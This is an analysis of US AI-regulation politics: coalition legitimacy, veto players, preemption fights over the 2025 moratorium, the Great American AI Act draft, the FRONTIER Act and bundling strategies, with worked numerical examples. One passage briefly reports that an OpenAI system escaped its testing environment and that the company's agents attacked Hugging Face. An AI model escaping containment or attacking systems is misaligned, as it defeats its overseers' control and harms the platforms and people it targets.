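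The poll is some help in answering the charge, but it is the institute's own, and few people would choose "lightly regulated" over human control when neither option mentions a drawback. Organisers can also exaggerate public support. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting by saying that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. That is well above any figure the institute published from its own poll a month later.

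Better evidence comes from organisations with no stake in the declaration. AP-NORC, a survey partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In NBC's exit poll the next month, most voters called AI and data centres an important factor in their vote. So it would be very hard to argue that safety donors invented the public's unease.

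The unease is a mandate to act on AI, but not necessarily in the way catastrophic-risk advocates want. Existential risk came last among the public's worries in the 2025 Seismic Foundation poll. A legislator could therefore accept all these polls, pass a law on chatbots and children, and feel they had done what the public asked.

### Telling real legitimacy from borrowed legitimacy

A coalition has borrowed its legitimacy if it uses the names of popular organisations but would act the same way without those organisations. Outsiders can check for this in several ways.

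The most direct evidence that the coalition represents unions and churches in more than name is that they can change a demand, choose a negotiator or reject a deal with Congress. A seat on the steering committee would be a start, but it means little if donors can always outvote whoever holds it. The coalition could also publish the changes that partners made to a draft, including those its founders opposed.

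Funding affects how much an endorsement is worth. A family group that depends on a grant from the convener has a reason to sign even a bad proposal, so by Calvert's reasoning a legislator learns less from its signature. The grant may have had no influence, but outsiders can't know that, and they will be more suspicious if they learn about the grant from an opponent. A coalition can reduce the damage by disclosing its donors and any grants its founders make to its members.

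Partners also need to be able to refuse. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's separate statement made the declaration look less united, but it is some of the best evidence that the signatories were not simply lending their names. Leicht's alternative, many narrow groups that each credibly speak for one constituency, relies on the same independence. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups can join a broad coalition for one demand and stay out of the next. This is easier for a union funded by its members' dues than for a nonprofit that would have to close if the coalition's main donor left.

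## Why blocking AI laws is easier than passing them

Supporters of a law must win at every stage of the process, so opponents can block it by winning at any one of them. Partners who are free to refuse cause little trouble in a coalition that only wants to stop something, because refusing is all the coalition has to do. They cause trouble when the coalition needs them to approve a law.

Suppose a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then both chambers must agree on one text and the president must sign it. If the bill has a 70 per cent chance at each of these six stages, and the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is about 12 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance at each stage, it would fail nearly half the time.

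### Veto players

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) gives a general account of why some political systems change their laws less easily than others. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. Each veto player accepts only proposals it prefers to existing policy, so change is possible only if some proposal satisfies all of them. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but can't enlarge it.

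Suppose AI rules are placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban). The House majority wants 30, the 60th senator wants 50 and the president wants 20, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its own position. If the status quo is 0, the House will accept anything below 60, the senator anything below 100 and the president anything below 40, so any law between 0 and 40 can pass.

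Now suppose state laws have already raised the strictness of the rules companies follow to 25. The House and the senator will accept only something stricter than that, and the president only something milder, so Congress can't change the rules. Strong state laws can make a federal law harder to pass, even though most of the people involved want one. Adding a second subject to the bill may make a deal possible again, which is one reason to trade votes across issues.

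### The advantage of defending existing law

Research on lobbying suggests that opponents of a proposal have a large advantage. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most lobbying campaigns in Washington left policy unchanged, though the changes that did occur were usually substantial. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay used interviews with hundreds of lobbyists to estimate that it took about 3.5 lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it. The true ratio may be lower, because supporters may send more lobbyists when a proposal is already in trouble, which would make lobbying in favour look less effective than it is.

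Frontier AI companies and catastrophic-risk advocates each defend part of the status quo. If Congress passes nothing, the companies avoid strict federal rules and the advocates keep state laws from being preempted. But the companies need a new federal law to remove state rules altogether, and the advocates need one to get federal audits. Each side can therefore block what the other wants, and each has something to offer.

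Blocking laws also helps catastrophic-risk advocates less than it helps most of their partners. A child-safety group that saves a state chatbot law gets most of what it wanted. But if every bill fails, companies will keep building more powerful models under only a few state laws, which is dangerous if the advocates are right about the risk.

### Losses and uncertain gains

People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, students choosing between gambles typically gave losses a little more than twice the weight of gains. Suppose a deal would give a union federal protection for whistleblowers, which it values at 10, but remove a state law it values at 6. If the union weighed gains and losses equally, it would accept. If it counts losses at 2.25 times their size, the deal is worth 10 − 13.5 =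 −3.5, and it refuses. Organisations may be more deliberate than students choosing between gambles, but union leaders answer to members who will notice the loss of an existing law.

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that people who weigh gains and losses equally can still reject a beneficial change because some of them don't know whether they will gain or lose.

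Imagine 100 local unions voting on whether to support a federal AI law. Sixty would gain 2 points each and 40 would lose 2 points each, so the law would pass 60–40 if everyone knew the result in advance. But only 45 know that they will gain. The other 55 know that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each therefore expects

(15 × 2 − 40 × 2) / 55,

or about −0.9 points, and votes no. The law fails 55–45. If somebody had imposed it anyway, the 60 winners would then have voted to keep it.

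Frontier AI laws create a lot of this uncertainty because they leave an agency to decide who may audit a model and what counts as passing. Settling more of these questions in the bill would help in the example above, but it would hurt if the details showed that most of the partners would lose.

### Negative coalitions

*The Semblance of Democratic Revolution* (Mark Beissinger, 2013) describes what happens when people agree only on what they oppose. It covers Ukraine's Orange Revolution of late 2004, when huge crowds protested against a rigged presidential election and forced a new vote. Beissinger used two surveys to compare the protesters with people who had supported the revolution from home, opposed it or stayed out of it.

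Most participants in Ukraine's Orange Revolution were only weakly committed to democratic aims, although its leaders had presented it as a struggle for democracy. They also disagreed about basic policy. They were united by opposition to the people in power and by cultural loyalties that the leaders had appealed to. Beissinger called this a negative coalition, and argued that such coalitions grow fast because members don't have to agree on a programme, and then govern badly for the same reason. The new president, Viktor Yushchenko, dismissed Prime Minister Yulia Tymoshenko, his main ally in the protests, in September 2005, about seven months after appointing her.

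A coalition that lobbies to block AI laws has the same basic structure as a revolution, although the two differ in many ways. One difference is that the coalition's members are organisations with staff and stated positions, so they can find out how far they disagree before they win. A simple example shows the shared structure.

### One coalition, two votes

A safety group, a union and a child-safety group belong to the same alliance. The table uses invented scores to show how each group would value three possible federal laws compared with the status quo.

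| Proposal | Safety group | Union | Child-safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on state AI laws, with nothing in return | −3 | −3 | −4 |
| Federal audits of frontier models in exchange for broad preemption | +6 | −2 | −3 |
| The same audits, with preemption only of state rules on catastrophic risk | +4 | 0 | 0 |

All three groups prefer the status quo to the first proposal, so they oppose it without having to discuss why. Only the safety group supports the second proposal, which includes the audits it has wanted for years. Its two partners oppose it because they would lose state laws and get nothing they value. Union members would be safer too if the audits worked, but a union that doubts the danger will give little weight to that benefit.

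The second proposal's scores add up to +1, so in principle the safety group could compensate the others and still come out ahead. In practice it has little to offer them, so the compensation would have to come from the bill itself. The third proposal provides it by leaving the other groups' state laws alone. This proposal lowers the safety group's score by 2 points, because states could no longer write their own stricter catastrophic-risk rules.

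If the third proposal isn't available, the safety group has to decide whether to accept the second. Accepting it would gain the group 6 points but might leave it without allies the next time somebody proposes a ban like the first. Refusing would keep the alliance together but give up the audits. The decision depends on how likely another attempt at a ban is and whether the safety group could defeat it alone.

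### The 2025 moratorium

The fight over the moratorium on state AI laws closely resembled the case in the first row of the table. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of its budget bill, and the Senate then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on a five-year version that would have spared some child-safety laws, but withdrew after opponents objected that the exceptions were too weak. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Cruz had championed the measure and voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, so the count greatly overstates how many senators objected to preemption. The opponents had to agree on little, because voting to remove the moratorium didn't commit anyone to a federal rule.

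### The offer of June 2026

The first serious offer of something in return came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

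The draft also included the outside audits that advocates had been asking for. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent organisations to carry them out. The sponsors had also added much else. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions from several existing bipartisan bills, on subjects such as workforce training, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres.

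In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI's risks cross state lines, and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of Congress and president.

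Reports differed on which state laws the bill would override. The Washington Examiner wrote that the draft would not override Illinois's new frontier law, SB 315. But Trahan's office said in a document quoted by Roll Call that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office's account is better evidence because it comes from the bill's sponsor, and DLA Piper also thought all three laws could be preempted. In the same document, the office also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

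### Who rejected it

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Earlier that week, ARI, one of the main safety groups in Washington, had begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling.

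Others rejected the draft for a variety of reasons:

- The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies.
- The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, said it traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws for nothing.
- J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the safety rules would work without federal staff to enforce them.
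- NetChoice, which represents technology companies, thought the audits so aggressive that they might expose trade secrets.
- Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, said preemption was a "non-starter".

These critics could not have written a bill together, since Public Citizen wanted stronger enforcement and NetChoice wanted weaker audits. But they didn't need to agree, because each objection made the draft harder to pass. The sponsors also had trouble with the White House, which, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

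Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported independent audits, but still opposed the bill because of preemption.

### Was it a good trade?

Leicht thought the safety groups had rejected a good offer. In his view, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state frontier laws into federal law and made them easier to enforce. He argued that the groups should have weighed that gain against the drawbacks of preemption instead of dismissing it. He criticized ARI's advertisements in particular, which left out the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

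Leicht blames the alliance that defeated the moratorium. He says it is very good at stopping proposals but can't easily change direction, because most of its members would never accept preemption in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. A safety group that depends on these partners can't accept that trade either (second row of the table).

He admits that the draft was probably never going to pass. He worries more about the lesson for other politicians. A politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about an issue such as privacy or copyright might conclude that proposing a compromise leads to hostile advertising in their own constituency.

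The groups mainly replied that the floor was too low. Steinhauser said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Whether the draft did so depends on what one counts. It kept much of what the three states required on catastrophic risk, and state attorneys general could still help enforce those requirements, though the federal government could take over their lawsuits. Other state laws, such as the one on training data, would have lost force with no federal equivalent to replace them. For three years, no state could have responded to a new danger in model development, even though AI changes so quickly that the best models of 2023 are already obsolete.

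Tech Oversight's claim that the public would get nothing in return is harder to defend. It makes sense only if federal audits of frontier models are worthless, and some of the advocates' partners believe something close to that.

The other reply, which Leicht attributes to the safety groups, is that Congress will have to offer better terms as states pass more laws and voters worry more about AI, so it is worth defeating a premature deal. He considers this choice reasonable, though he thinks it has significant drawbacks.

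Suppose an offer is worth 50 to a safety group and would certainly become law if the group accepted it. If the group refuses, it keeps state laws worth 20 and may later get a law worth 80 in their place. Refusing is better if the chance of the later law is above 50 per cent. If the state laws were worth nothing, that chance would have to exceed 62.5 per cent. Strong state laws therefore make it easier for the group to refuse, which is one reason the industry wants to remove them.

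Waiting is also harder to justify if something terrible could happen in the meantime. If the safety group loses 10 points by going a year or two without federal audits, the required chance rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. People who expect dangerous AI very soon should count that loss as larger. The group's partners may feel no such hurry, since a union that already has the state laws it wants loses little by waiting. So members of the same coalition can agree about how the politics will develop and still disagree about when to settle.

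### The FRONTIER Act

The next offer came after only seven weeks. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, which took the draft's frontier rules and left most of the rest behind. The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when deploying it, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents.
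- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed outside organisation must continually assess whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible.

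Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would forbid states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The auditing clause also covers any rule related to catastrophic risk that requires approval before a model is trained or released, so a state could not set up its own licensing system for dangerous models.

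A court might read the word "new" as sparing laws already in force, though the sponsors don't intend that. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
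| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| State laws kept | Laws on the use or deployment of AI | Laws on use and deployment, the protection of minors, government purchasing, and general laws that don't target AI developers |

The preemption is much narrower than before, but it has no time limit. In June, child-safety and consumer groups had reason to fear losing state laws of their own. The July bill expressly lets states regulate chatbots to protect children, and the concession now comes mainly from catastrophic-risk advocates, who would exchange their own state laws for a federal one. This nearly matches the third row of the table.

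Two provisions of the bill strengthen the "floor and ceiling" complaint. Officials can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Yet section 9 applies to developers of any AI model, including those below the thresholds. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with less computing power, federal officials could not bring it under the Act's reporting rules, and states could not write their own.

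Timing is another weakness. Companies would have a year after the bill became law to publish their safety frameworks, but section 9's override of state laws has no such delay, so for a time neither state nor federal rules might apply. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, liked the bill but asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

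### Whether holding out worked

Several people who had disliked the June draft welcomed the July bill, and *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, collects their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode, the youth organisation that Leicht admires, found it meaningfully better than the draft, and Leicht thought it "actually worth going for". A sponsor's press release can be expected to quote supporters, and this one quotes neither ARI nor any union. Their absence doesn't prove that they opposed the bill, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole blocking coalition had come to support it.

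The groups that held out rejected a broad form of preemption and soon saw a narrower proposal, which is some evidence that holding out helped. It is also evidence against Leicht's fear that the campaign would scare off politicians looking for a compromise, at least in Trahan's case.

But rejection may not have produced the better bill. The sponsors had published a draft for comment, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that he had backed the draft so that they could develop something better. Researchers who suggested changes may have achieved as much as the groups that bought advertisements. It also helped that, in the week the bill appeared, an OpenAI system escaped from its testing environment and agents from the company attacked the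 AI platform Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and another sponsor, cited the escape as a reason for the bill.

The new bill had not become law either. A better offer is worth having only if somebody can get it through Congress.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's progress

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never backed a federal requirement for outside audits before. OpenAI's support may reassure legislators who worry that audits would cripple the industry. It is weaker evidence that the audits are strict, because the bill would also free OpenAI from several state laws.

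The endorsement also did little to bring the safety groups and the company together. The next day ARI and its co-signers asked the Senate for federal standards that leave states free to go further, a condition that section 9 doesn't meet.

Also on September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other House members urged their leaders to act. Their letter, announced in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), described the recent incidents as warning shots and said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was further behind. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it after the day it was introduced, when the House referred it to the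 Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee.

Supporters of regulation have also split their efforts among different proposals. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Each plan may have merits that the FRONTIER Act lacks, but legislators who want stricter rules can fail to change the law if they support different bills. Their opponents don't have to offer an alternative.

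A bill must also become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or it lapses. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it back to committee, while the state laws it was meant to replace would stay in force without another vote.

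## Combining catastrophic-risk rules with other AI issues in one law

Sponsors of a frontier AI bill that lacks votes may gain them by adding something that other legislators want. Such bundling is a form of vote trading, or logrolling, in which legislators support one another's proposals. It can allow two bills that would fail separately to pass as one law. It also broadens the coalition's agenda, even if each partner joined for a single issue.

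### How a trade works

Suppose a legislature has three blocs of equal size. The first wants audits of frontier models, the second wants rules to protect children from chatbots, and the third wants neither. The scores show how much each bloc values each proposal compared with existing law.

| Proposal | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier audits | +5 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
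| Child-safety rules | −1 | +5 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Both together | +4 | +4 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |
| Extra clause | +1 | −5 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| All three together | +5 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |

The trade works because the first two blocs each care much more about one issue than about the other. Each gives up 1 point to gain 5. If the second bloc lost 6 points from audits instead of 1, it would refuse.

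The extra clause might be preemption of state AI laws, which the second bloc strongly opposes because it has state laws to defend. The first and third blocs like the clause, so they could vote to add it as an amendment. The third bloc has a second reason to do so, because it wants the bill to fail. If the first bloc considers only the 1 point it would gain from the clause, it will help defeat a bill worth 4 points to it.

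### Who writes the package

If a bundle gives its supporters a large gain, someone else can take part of that gain without losing their votes. Suppose a committee chair adds a clause that reduces the gain for each of the first two blocs from 4 points to 1. Both would still vote for the package, but they would lose most of the benefit of their trade.

Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia showed that an agenda setter who can split and recombine proposals can pass a set of bills that leaves every voter worse off. Casella and Macé (2020) explain the result in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal gives one voter 3 points and takes 2 from each of the others, so all three fail alone. A bundle of all three would leave every voter 1 point worse off, so it fails too. But the agenda setter can write three bills, each containing half of two proposals. Each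 bill gives two voters half a point and takes 2 points from the third, so it passes 2–1. Together the bills enact all three proposals in full, and every voter ends up 1 point worse off.

Legislators can amend real bills, and few proposals split so neatly. Still, a safety group that offers its support before seeing the final text gives the drafters this kind of power.

### The paradox of vote trading

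Vote trades can also hurt people who take no part in them. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of individually sensible trades can leave everyone worse off. Their example has three voters and six proposals, here labelled A to F.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| B | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| C | +2 | −4 | +3 |
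| D | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| E | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| F | +2 | +3 | −4 |
| All six | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Without trades, every proposal passes 2–1 and each voter gains 2 points. But voters 2 and 3 can do better by trading votes. Voter 2 agrees to vote against A, which voter 3 hates, and voter 3 votes against B in return. Both proposals fail, leaving voters 2 and 3 with 4 points each and voter 1 with −4.

Voter 1 then makes a similar deal with voter 2 to defeat C and D, and another with voter 3 to defeat E and F. In each deal, the two partners gain 2 points each and the third voter loses 6. After all three deals, nothing has passed and everyone has zero. Voter 1 would have been worse off refusing to trade, staying at −4 after the first deal.

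A broad coalition with six popular AI proposals could lose all of them this way if its members make private deals in pairs. It would do better to negotiate as a group. In the example, all three voters together would agree to cancel the trades. Casella and Thomas Palfrey later proved that, if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result that no alternative improves for everyone, though people may not find that sequence. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the same paradox under a unanimity rule, so requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient.

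### Broken promises, vetoes and courts

Suppose the first two blocs in the earlier example vote on their proposals separately, with child safety first. Once the child-safety rules pass, the second bloc has what it wanted and would gain a point by voting against audits. Putting both proposals in one bill removes this temptation. People who expect to deal with each other for years may keep their promises even without a joint bill, because breaking one would lose them later deals.

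Such promises can be fragile. Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned her deal with Senator Ted Cruz on the 2025 moratorium after one day. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, says this had a "serious chilling effect" on her relations with Cruz, whose help she needed a year later for a package of her own.

Even after a combined law passes, some parts may last longer than others. A later Congress could cut the budget for frontier AI audits, but people could still use a right to sue over deepfakes because private lawsuits don't depend on that funding.

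A veto blocks the whole package. If each of five parts has an independent 10 per cent chance of provoking a veto, the package has a 41 per cent chance of being vetoed. The risk falls if the package also contains something the president badly wants.

Courts can usually strike down one part of a law and leave the rest, but this may undo the bargain behind the law. Judges have blocked several state laws on children's online safety because they probably violated free speech rights. A child-safety group that fears the same result might ask for a clause that voids the whole law if the child-safety part is struck down. This would protect the bargain, but the catastrophic-risk audits would then depend on a lawsuit over the child-safety rules.

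### Omnibus bills in Congress

Congress routinely combines separate measures in one bill. Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001), a study of omnibus bills, describes how leaders attach measures that might fail alone to a core that has wide support, often because Congress has to pass it. Legislators who dislike an attachment still hesitate to vote against the core, and presidents hesitate to veto it.

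A bundle of frontier audits and child-safety rules differs from this because Congress can adjourn without passing either part, even though both may be popular. The annual defence policy bill is a better vehicle. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin tried to add measures on explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to it, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

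The success of omnibus bills doesn't prove that attaching a measure helps it pass, since the core of the bill would usually have passed anyway and leaders may choose attachments that are already close to passing. Legislators can also remove attachments before the bill passes, as they did with the 2025 moratorium.

### How voters react to bundles

Bundling may also change what the public thinks of a proposal. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where activists behind the Green New Deal wanted to combine emissions cuts with jobs, housing and other social programmes.

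Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested this strategy for climate policy in 2020. They ran two conjoint experiments, in which people judge hypothetical policy packages whose contents vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each policy raises or lowers support. According to Auburn University, which later hosted a talk by Bergquist, the study used a representative sample of 2,476 Americans and 40 climate, social and economic policies. Affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and a job guarantee each made climate packages more popular, especially among people of colour.

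Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* reports that adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs to climate policy raised public support by 6 to 14 percentage points. The extra support came mainly from the left, so these additions could increase total support while widening the gap between the parties.

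UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* reports a later, less encouraging experiment. Researchers asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies, either alone or paired with one other measure.

| Measure added to the climate policy | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure spending | About the same as climate policy alone |
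| Economic redistribution | About the same as climate policy alone |
| Social justice policy, such as race and gender quotas for contracts | Lower among conservatives and moderates, no higher among liberals |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | Lower among liberals and moderates, no higher among conservatives |

Anthropocene Magazine's *When it comes to climate action, beware the policy bundle* (2024) reports that combining climate action with a pause on regulations reduced polarisation only because it made liberals like climate action less. A concession to the other party therefore does not necessarily attract its voters.

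The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The earlier one found its largest gains from jobs and other economic measures, while the later one found that economic additions did no harm and that the losses came from other subjects. Matt Burgess, one of the later study's researchers, suggested that redistribution has more supporters because the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. Other climate studies have found that compensating people who bear a policy's costs can raise support across ideological groups.

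If AI policy works similarly, help for displaced workers would be a safer addition to a frontier AI bill than rules on bias or political censorship, and preemption might repel supporters of regulation without winning over anyone else. This is only a guess, because opinions about AI are newer and less partisan. Unlike survey respondents, legislators also have to bargain, and one may vote for an unpopular package because of a single clause that matters in one state.

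### What AI laws have combined

Recent AI laws and bills range from a few closely related rules to an entire national policy.

| Law or bill | Catastrophic-risk rules | Combined with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety protocols, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Whistleblower protection, a public computing cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Whistleblower protection, a public computing cluster | Law in 2025 |
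| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports | Very little | Signed in 2025 with agreed amendments |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Bans on some uses, rules for high-risk uses, labelling | Law in 2024, revision proposed in 2025 |
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Risk protocols, reports to the federal government | Child safety, deepfakes, job reports, platform liability, preemption | Stalled in 2026 |
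| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause, new federal department | Nothing outside advanced AI | Announced in 2026, not law |

### California and New York

The two California bills are the most useful comparison because they had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and went to the same governor, Gavin Newsom. Both also added the same main provisions to their catastrophic-risk rules, so bundling can't explain why one failed and the other passed.

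When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53 required much less of companies, dropping the audits and the shutdown requirement. The politics had also changed. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended more transparency, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

California benefited from keeping AI issues in separate bills. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes. If they had all been in one bill with SB 1047's frontier rules, he would have had to sign or veto everything together. He might have signed, but the sponsors of the other 17 had no reason to take that risk. California's constitution also limits each law to one subject, although courts interpret the limit leniently.

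New York passed its frontier law, the RAISE Act, with almost no provisions on other issues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. In both states, sponsors won the governor's signature by weakening the frontier rules, not by adding benefits for other groups. But Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governorships, and neither legislature needs 60 per cent of its members to end debate, so sponsors needed to win over fewer legislators than they would in Congress.

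### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the strongest example of catastrophic-risk rules succeeding as part of a much wider law. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 mainly to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

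Being part of a wider law probably helped the rules for the underlying models pass. By late 2023 governments had spent more than two years on the law and wanted a result, so when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, they were holding up an agreement that many others needed. A separate law on frontier models would have had to start from the beginning. But bundling was only one cause. Europe also had few frontier companies to protect, and the popularity of ChatGPT had made the issue urgent.

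A broad law can create trouble later, because a complaint about one part is a reason to reopen all of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the AI Act that would postpone many rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months but leave the main duties for systemic-risk models in place. In this case the catastrophic-risk chapter held up better than the rules around it, which were costly for many more companies.

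### Senator Blackburn's package

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was the broadest attempt to do something similar in the United States. Her office's December summary, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), organised it around the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. The bill would include the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) for children, which requires platforms to guard against harms to minors, and the NO FAKES Act for creators, which lets people sue over AI imitations of their voice or likeness.

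The draft also contained substantial rules on frontier AI. Developers would have to follow protocols for catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to National Law Review. The draft would also create an anonymous channel for reporting critical safety incidents, require quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI, and preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to a section-by-section summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

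In April 2026 Blackburn's office announced that conservatives, creators' groups, child-safety campaigners and advocates of responsible AI supported the bill (*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, 2026). So the combined bill attracted a varied coalition, as the theory predicts.

Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported that the version under negotiation with the White House in June was a different trade, which would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. None of these measures concerns catastrophic risk. If negotiators had dropped the frontier rules, that would be a bad sign for advocates who rely on a wide package, because negotiators who simplify a bundle are likely to keep the parts with the most determined supporters.

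The trade fit Blackburn's 2025 argument that Congress could not block the states until it passed federal protections such as KOSA, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation*. But some supporters of each half of the package objected to the other. Axios reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preemption, and that White House officials disagreed about how far it should go. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wanted relief from state AI rules, called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because the child-safety measures would restrict speech. Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not preempt every state law on AI or child safety, but narrowing preemption also made the deal less attractive to people who wanted preemption.

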